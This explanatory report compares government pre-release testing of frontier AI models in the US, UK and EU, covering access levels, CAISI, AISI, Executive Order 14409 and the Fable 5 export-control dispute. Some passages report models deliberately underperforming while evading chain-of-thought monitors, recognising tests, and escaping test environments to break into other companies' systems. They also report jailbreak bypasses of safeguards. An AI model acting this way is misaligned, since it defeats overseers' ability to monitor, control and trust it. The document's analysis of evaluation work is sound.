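# Government testing of frontier AI models before release in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

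## What pre-release testing is and who carries it out

In pre-release testing, someone outside the company that built an AI model examines the model before the company offers it to customers or the public. Governments focus this testing mainly on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Testers check whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether it might act in ways its operators cannot control, and how well the developer's safeguards withstand attacks.

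The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have each set up arrangements for pre-release testing since 2023. American developers voluntarily submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and to the security agencies. In the UK, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, tests models by agreement with the companies. The EU places legal duties on developers, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces.

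### How a test runs

A test starts when the developer gives the testers access to the model, usually through an API (application programming interface). The testers' software sends text to the model over this connection and gets its replies, while the model stays on the developer's computers. They may test the version the developer intends to sell or a checkpoint, a copy saved during training.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do. Many evaluations are sets of questions with a marking scheme, which a second AI model applies to the answers. Others give the model tools and a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to find text hidden in a target computer system, and a program can score the attempt by checking for that text. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. Some participants work on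 a task with the model's help and others with existing tools such as internet search, and the testers compare how far they get.

Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave or defeat its safeguards. A biologist, for example, might spend days questioning a model, changing approach in response to its answers. This is closer to real use than a fixed set of questions, but it takes a lot of expert labour, and red-teamers usually try each scenario only once, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* of October 2024.

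The testers then report their findings to the developer, ideally early enough for it to act on them before launch. In July 2025, CAISI specialists attacked OpenAI's agent systems, such as ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user, to help the company find and fix security holes. The developer ordinarily still decides whether to launch the model as it stands, add safeguards, restrict who may use it or hold it back. At launch, developers commonly publish a "system card", a long document on the model's risks and test results, and may cite outside findings there to support their own judgement. Anthropic, for instance, rated the risk from Claude Fable 5.1's ability to automate AI research as low and added that outside testing had produced findings consistent with that rating. The British institute warned in 2024 that the science was too young for such tests to certify a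 model as safe.

Testers often have little time. Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet the AI Act's duties, accept that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. AISI and the research group Apollo Research had no more than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repeat those that failed. But if testing takes longer, the developer may keep changing the model, and the released version may then differ from the one tested.

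### Levels of access

When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. How well testers can tell which is true depends on how much access they have to the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide model access into black-box (evaluators see only the model's outputs), grey-box (they also see some of its internal workings) and white-box (they see all of its internal workings). They treat access to documents and time for testing separately from model access, since a tester can have plenty of one and little of another.

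Ordinary queries are the shallowest level of access. The tester writes to the model and reads the reply, much as a customer would, and may find, for example, that the model refuses a harmful request stated plainly but complies when the same request is presented as fiction. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. One weakness is that testers can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a one-in-a-thousand behaviour and 300 tries, the chance is about 26%, so the testers would probably miss something that millions of users would soon encounter.

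A safeguards-removed model is a version given to testers with its refusals and filters reduced or removed, so that they can assess its underlying capability. Developers often call one form "helpful-only" because it has not been trained to decline harmful requests. The filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a developer can switch them off independently. If the public version declines every question about growing a dangerous virus, testers learn that the refusals work, but not whether the model could give accurate help without them. The safeguards-removed version answers the questions, and a virologist can mark the answers. Testers need to assess this capability because somebody may later find a way around the refusals.

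The next step is access to a model's visible reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and customers may see only a summary or nothing. A tester with the full text can sometimes see that a model got a chemistry problem wrong on purpose, which the wrong answer alone would not show. It is uncertain how long this will remain useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI's staff pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without their monitors detecting it.

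Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or skills. A tester with fine-tuning access might briefly train a model on worked examples of computer intrusion and then set it new problems. A sharp rise in the score would suggest that the model was already close to having a skill that questions alone had not revealed. The training and test problems have to differ, or the result will overstate what the model can do. Fine-tuning access also lets testers see what customers could do to a model if the developer sells them the same access. Charnock and colleagues place it in the grey-box tier together with log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. Testers can use log-probabilities to estimate how likely a rare answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

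The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Testers who can work with them directly can observe and alter the model's internal activity while it answers. They might, for example, look for a pattern that accompanies false statements and check whether it appears when the model denies having broken a rule. Neither questions nor ordinary fine-tuning can show that. Developers guard this kind of access most closely, because a leak of the weights could give the whole product to a competitor or a hostile state. Testers do not necessarily need a copy, since they can study a model's internals through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

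Internal documents contain information that testers cannot get by examining the model, such as what went into the training data and how the company ran its own tests. For example, a developer might report a reassuringly low score on a weapons test, and only the full internal record would show that staff ran the test with the safeguards switched on. A company that does not hand over such records can instead give an assurance about them. OpenAI once attested to METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, but METR could not verify this itself.

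Some evaluators now work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had closer access to the company than almost any outsiders before them but could not query the model involved, which shows that working inside a company does not guarantee more basic forms of access.

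### The testers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It is the companies' main contact in the US government for testing. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

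US security agencies formally entered the process in June 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that by August the NSA wanted access to all AI models.

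The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute, employs its own technical staff to test models. Its stated mission is to equip governments with "an empirical understanding" of advanced AI. The EU's AI Office is mainly a supervisor. Companies that sign the Code of Practice send it a Model Report on each of their most capable models, covering risks and safeguards, and commit to having qualified independent evaluators test those models.

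Outside evaluators are companies, nonprofits or academic groups independent of both the developer and the government. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for measuring how well models carry out long tasks on their own. Apollo Research tests models for deception, including behaving well because they recognise that they are being tested.

### The promises of 2023

Pre-release testing became a political commitment through two agreements made within four months of each other. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (American National Standards Institute, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments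 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' commitments. The companies promised "internal and external red-teaming" for all major public releases of new models within scope, drawing on independent experts. They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal harms such as bias. They also promised to publish reports on each significant new model, including their safety evaluations, and to work towards sharing information on dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments.

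Where these promises concerned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which the White House illustrated with GPT-4 and Claude 2. No company promised to show a model to a government before release. "External" could mean any outside expert the company chose, and Fortune (2023) noted that the pledges left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The White House called the promises a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

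Governments took on a role in the testing itself in November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that all participants in a session on 2 November recognised the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models against critical national security, safety and societal risks. They also acknowledged that models should be tested both before and after deployment. The participants were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the companies Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

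The governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring external evaluations of frontier models developed in their own countries. They planned to invest in public testing capability and, where it was safe, to share results with other countries where a model would be deployed. Britain launched the AI Safety Institute as its contribution, and the institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. In its press release, the UK government presented these steps as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. That was a fair description of the political change, but it overstated the obligations, because the participants only acknowledged responsibilities and stated plans, and no company committed itself to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

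### Where the three jurisdictions part

The three jurisdictions have since settled the questions left open at Bletchley in different ways, and they differ most on whether to compel developers. Executive Order 14409 expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and the UK's AISI also depends on consent, while the EU's AI Act places legal duties on developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out, but also that the US administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

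A related dispute is over how much a developer should disclose about training and whether testers should be able to fine-tune the model themselves. AISI asked for fine-tuning access in 2024. The Code requires signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term in technical detail. The choice of tester also matters, because government staff can use classified knowledge of weapons and hostile states, which METR and Apollo Research generally cannot. But a government that also buys and uses these models has its own interests in the result.

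How far any test result can be relied on is both a scientific and a political question, and it becomes harder to answer as models learn to recognise tests. The jurisdictions also differ in how much they make public. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

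At the Bletchley summit, governments gave the leading role to the country where a model is developed, while reserving the right of countries where it is deployed to protect their own citizens. Most of the leading Western developers are American. Under the 2026 order, the US government may get access to a covered model up to 30 days before the developer releases it to any other trusted partner.

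## The case for voluntary tests led by security agencies (United States)

Supporters of the American arrangement argue that companies cooperate more fully when the government does not threaten them. A developer that does not need a licence has less to fear from sharing an unreleased model or admitting a weakness in it. Supporters also argue that licensing would slow American companies in their competition with Chinese ones, and that the state's real interest in these models is national security, where its agencies know things that the companies do not.

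The Trump administration relies most on the argument about speed. In the opening section of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register, Trump attributes America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote in May 2026 that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster.

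The order also shows that the administration wants early access to models so it can help defenders. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. Such models can find flaws in software, and whoever has the models first can repair or exploit those flaws. To give defenders a head start, the government needs to see a model early but does not particularly need the power to forbid its release.

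### The testing agreements

CAISI made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. At the time, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 separately required companies to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the institute continued and took its present name in June 2025. It kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

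On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI Action Plan, though NIST did not explain what had changed. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies.

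They also allow testing in classified environments, where government staff can in principle test a model on problems based on secret material and check its answers against secret knowledge. CAISI convenes the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. Its members come from several agencies and regularly give CAISI feedback, and evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. CAISI can therefore draw on a specialist in, say, nuclear weapons without employing one.

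The 40-odd evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 are the best evidence that companies will cooperate without being compelled. Some were of advanced models that had still not been released. A company would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards removed, if it expected the government to use the results against it. But NIST gives the figure after describing tests both before and after release, so the number of pre-release tests may be lower. NIST also does not disclose whether any developer delayed or changed a model because of CAISI's findings.

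CAISI has little money for this work. Its operating budget is $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its part of the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall became director in spring 2026 after officials reportedly pushed out his predecessor, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, who had been in the job for four days.

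### The draft order of May 2026

The White House planned an executive order to bring the security agencies into pre-release testing, and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. The draft order would have let developers give the government up to 90 days with a highly capable model before other organisations received it.

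Trump gave competition with China as his reason for delaying the executive order. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* that Trump said the order "could have been a blocker".

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a call that Sacks made to the president that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that some in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. According to CGTN, White House staff had believed that Sacks supported the order. Several people gave Nextgov's reporters a more mundane explanation, that a number of chief executives could not attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). These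 accounts may all be true, but only the one about China comes from Trump himself.

The objection to a 90-day window had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that a participating company would launch its models later than a rival that stayed out. They also accept that officials who help choose a model's early recipients can favour some businesses over others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, doubted that CAISI could keep up, noting that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, about six models would be under review at any one time if reviews took 90 days, and about two if they took 30.

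Frazier and Rozenshtein reply that if the order were dropped, officials would still seek access to models before release, but privately and on terms that varied from case to case. After a serious AI-enabled cyberattack, a White House without a settled procedure would hastily improvise one and probably overreach. They therefore think opponents of regulation should welcome a mild procedure adopted in advance.

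Twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, Trump signed a revised order. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes. The order cut the 90-day period to 30 days, although some industry officials had wanted 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies had to consult.

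### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 of the order gave three departments 60 days to design the scheme. These were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had to consult the White House's national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department.

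The process starts with the classified cyber benchmark, on which the agencies set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train models to the test and for foreign states to learn which abilities worry the NSA. But developers also can't determine whether their own models are covered, and officials share their assessments with them only "as appropriate".

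A developer can ask the government about a model that is still under development. The director of the NSA decides whether the model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The decision depends only on cyber capability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify if it were poor at hacking. CAISI could still examine such a model under its own agreement with the developer.

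The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many reports, including Fortune (2026) and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), wrongly count the 30 days back from the model's wider release. If a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. The order sets no length for the period between the two releases and no rule for counting the days if a developer skips the trusted partners.

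While the government has the model, it must follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of theft or misuse by insiders. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, so a partner might be a company that runs a power grid or payment system.

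Supporters of the voluntary approach rely heavily on the last clause of section 3 of the order, which rules out mandatory licensing, but that clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves all agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's control of exports. It also prevents companies from using the order to enforce any right in court. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" but stresses how much institutional machinery it creates.

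### When a request becomes pressure

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic. On 9 June the company had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June the department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either one. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut off both models for everyone.

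The US government had tested Fable 5 before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the model's safeguards by the US government, the UK's AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden uses. After the launch, officials learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

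The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Officials quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company for not taking their concerns seriously. The same report described a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more powerful model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said that officials had asked it, without giving details, to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

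Anthropic later tested eight other models, some of them much weaker, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit code. It also reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that CAISI's researchers examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the account is more specific than the other side's anonymous statements. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the technique.

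On 25 June, while the controls were still in force, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the national cyber director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American developer to limit a model before launch. OpenAI agreed. It released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June and sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions while CAISI ran more tests. On 7 July it announced that the general launch would be on 9 July.

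Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the launch reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", but a White House official disputed the term. The official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the June order and described all tests and meetings with government experts as voluntary. A source familiar with the request had earlier told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos, and that the administration had not suddenly become more heavy-handed.

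OpenAI partly supports this reply. It presented its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive". But OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders who needed them.

A request is voluntary only if a company can refuse it without being punished. By that standard, the administration's reply is right about the law but unconvincing about what happened in June 2026. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit GPT-5.6, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's newest models off the market. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no approval existed. Fox Business reported that officials in three parts of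 the administration believed Anthropic could have avoided the export controls by engaging more deeply. If they were right, a company could be punished for cooperating too little.

Defenders of the voluntary system can answer that Anthropic had cooperated with the testing, and that the export controls responded to a flaw reported after the launch. This distinction between testing and enforcement is fair, but it means that taking part in the tests does not protect a developer from the sudden withdrawal of its model. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

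The episode also makes it harder to judge the claim that companies cooperate best when nobody threatens them. On the day the export controls ended, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its most significant models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this built on earlier work, but Anthropic made the promises after 18 days of controls, so they may show only that pressure also produces cooperation.

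### The framework of August 2026

The agencies had until 1 August to turn section 3 into a working framework. On 3 August, a White House official announced that they had finished on time. OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Anthropic said its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. The official did not immediately explain which measures the government would use or how it would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

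Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people the White House briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it applies to closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework defines neither condition clearly. During the 30 days, it would limit which employees could use a model and require secure storage and detailed access logs.

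The framework does not cover open models, whose weights anyone can download. This spares American open-model developers a delay while they compete with increasingly capable Chinese open models, but is hard to defend on security grounds. No developer can recall an open model once people have copied it, whereas Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones.

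Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints. Testers then examine nearly the same product customers will receive. But a developer who learns of a serious problem a few weeks before launch has less time to retrain the model and more reason to rely on an added filter.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft of the framework, while many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to be left out. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers worried customers would come to prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Semafor reported a concern that companies that had not been briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the terms. It also quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market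 think tank, who called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more burdensome than Biden's approach. Sacks had reportedly raised the same fear in May, so some of the strongest doubts about the scheme come from people who share the administration's dislike of regulation.

### CAISI beside the NSA and the cyber director

The June order does not name CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, only a consulting role in designing the scheme, and the NSA decides which models are covered. CAISI remains important because it has the agreements with developers and experience testing their models. It ran the additional tests of GPT-5.6 and the tests of Fable 5's repaired safeguards.

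The national cyber director's office has a more political role. It advises on which models are covered, and it was one of the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Roughly, CAISI tests models and deals with the companies' technical staff, the NSA judges cyber capability, and the cyber director's office helps decide what the White House will ask of a developer. This division is not firm. The NSA was seeking access to all AI models by August, and the framework assigns the review to officials from several parts of the administration.

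Spreading the work across agencies brings in more expertise, but it can leave a company unsure whose view counts. In the ten weeks to the end of June, Anthropic dealt with the cyber director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the national security agencies. Axios found that the agencies negotiating with developers sometimes disagreed.

### The Super Intelligence Force

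Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding". Five days after the signing, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Carter (2026) in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

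The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. It has no announced role in running tests. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, will lead a working group on the September accord. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability".

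Its most direct link to testing is a demand that companies report incidents. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and a vice chair of the task force, will build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such reports could reveal problems that testing before release misses. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon's researchers found a technique within days of the launch that thousands of hours of earlier testing had missed. The reports could also help CAISI and the NSA decide what to look for in the next model.

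*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They sounded like regulators, but the White House said the first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. A company that reported late would therefore have to guess how the government might respond, and the clearest precedent was the export control order against Anthropic.

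## The case for a public testing institute working by agreement (United Kingdom)

The British government has much less power over the leading AI developers than the US Commerce Department showed in June 2026. Most companies that build the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company. Supporters of the British approach argue that a country in this position gains more by being useful to developers than by threatening them. If government scientists can find faults that a company's own staff missed, the company has a reason to show them its next model.

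Supporters of the institute, like those of the American system, also argue that companies are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. AISI is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or block a launch. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made a version of this argument in a written answer of March 2026, saying that close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks". The website Parallel Parliament republishes his answer on its page *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

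The government has kept regulation separate from this work. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. In reply, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described the institute's research and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework" and that this was a job for democratic institutions. A government without its own experts has to take a developer's word for what a model can do, or pay someone else to check.

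AISI's testing of Anthropic's Mythos model is the best evidence that this approach can work. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. No British law required Anthropic to provide it. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

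### How AISI chooses and tests models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) does not try to test every model. According to its 2024 account of its methods, it concentrated in its first year on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems. One way to identify these in advance is by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. AISI acknowledged that this method could miss some risky systems. For example, a small model trained specifically on biological data might use little compute and still be dangerous.

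The AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests open models, which it can do without anyone's permission. Its website features a recent comparison of the hacking skills of open models, including the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of closed models. But AISI can start such tests only after a model is released.

The institute's main test areas are cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and safeguards. Testers assess autonomy by examining whether a model could do AI research by itself, copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute also studies whether AI systems reliably behave as intended and how they might influence people's views.

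To design a test, AISI first works out how a harm could come about, which it calls risk modelling. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, the questions put to the model should sound like ones such a person would ask, and testers may take them from recorded conversations with such people. Some harms are too dangerous to test directly, so testers substitute a safer task and ask specialists whether success at it is a fair guide to success at the dangerous one. They also need a baseline for the scores, such as the performance of human experts, novices or earlier models.

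The tests have to cover many areas of hacking. AISI found that a model's performance could vary greatly between them, so testers can infer little about the others from a poor result in one.

In 2024, AISI was piloting three tiers of testing to cope with short deadlines:

| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting |
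| Standard | Some manual work, including new attacks and some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study | Several weeks |

Worrying or surprising results at one tier lead to more intensive tests at the next. This saves expert time, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody may order the tests that would have found it. AISI described the reliability of the lower tiers as an open scientific question. It had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which would have been enough for light tests and perhaps hurried standard ones, but not for the elevated tier.

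AISI's findings are most useful to a developer when they are specific. If testers explain which attack got past a model's safeguards, the company can try to block it before launch. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the aim was to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. That is a sign of useful work, though we cannot tell from the number alone how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the companies fixed.

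AISI writes its tests with Inspect, open-source software that it built. An evaluator can use Inspect to put questions to a model, hold a longer conversation with it, give it tools for a task and have a second model grade the results. Without such software, each new testing group would have to build these functions itself. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect. This gives AISI some influence over how others test models, including models that AISI never sees before release.

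### Staff, money and computing power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. Its budget is at least five times CAISI's operating budget of $15 million, although AISI also funds a broad research programme. It can also award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers working on ways to reduce risks from AI.

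The November 2026 Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The announcement did not divide the sum between these purposes, so it is unclear how much AISI will get.

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computing, which it shares with other users. This includes the AI Research Resource. The government chose Isambard-AI for that resource in 2023, promising one of Europe's most powerful supercomputers (UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). Closed models usually stay on the developer's computers, so AISI's computing power is more useful for experiments on open models, such as fine-tuning them or studying their internal workings.

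The institute has attracted researchers who could earn more in industry. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister on AI. Other senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider this recruitment one of AISI's successes. The Commons committee attributes the institute's work to both its access to talent and voluntary cooperation.

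It is less certain that researchers come because AISI is not a regulator. They may come for access to unreleased models and plenty of computing power, which a regulator could also offer. Keeping them is also difficult. AISI's website still listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist in June 2026, but that October he appeared before the committee as co-founder and chief scientist of another organisation, Resolution.

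### What the agreements cover

AISI says on its website that the two main things it gets from developers are access to leading models before release and "privileged access to their development approaches". It says the second helps it support the companies' decisions about safety. AISI has also signed a new memorandum of understanding on research with Google DeepMind. Such memoranda set out what the parties intend to do together and are usually not legally binding.

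This summary does not specify how early a company should provide a model, whether AISI gets a version without safeguards, or what the company must do if testers find a serious problem. These details determine how useful the access is. A developer that sent AISI a finished model two days before launch could reasonably claim to have given access before release, although AISI would barely have time to run its automated tests.

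AISI gained access to models before release gradually. By October 2024, almost a year after the Bletchley summit, it had completed "several" pre-release tests. A year later, Narayan told Parliament that the institute had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). That total covers tests both before and after release, so it does not show how often AISI tested a model early enough to influence its launch.

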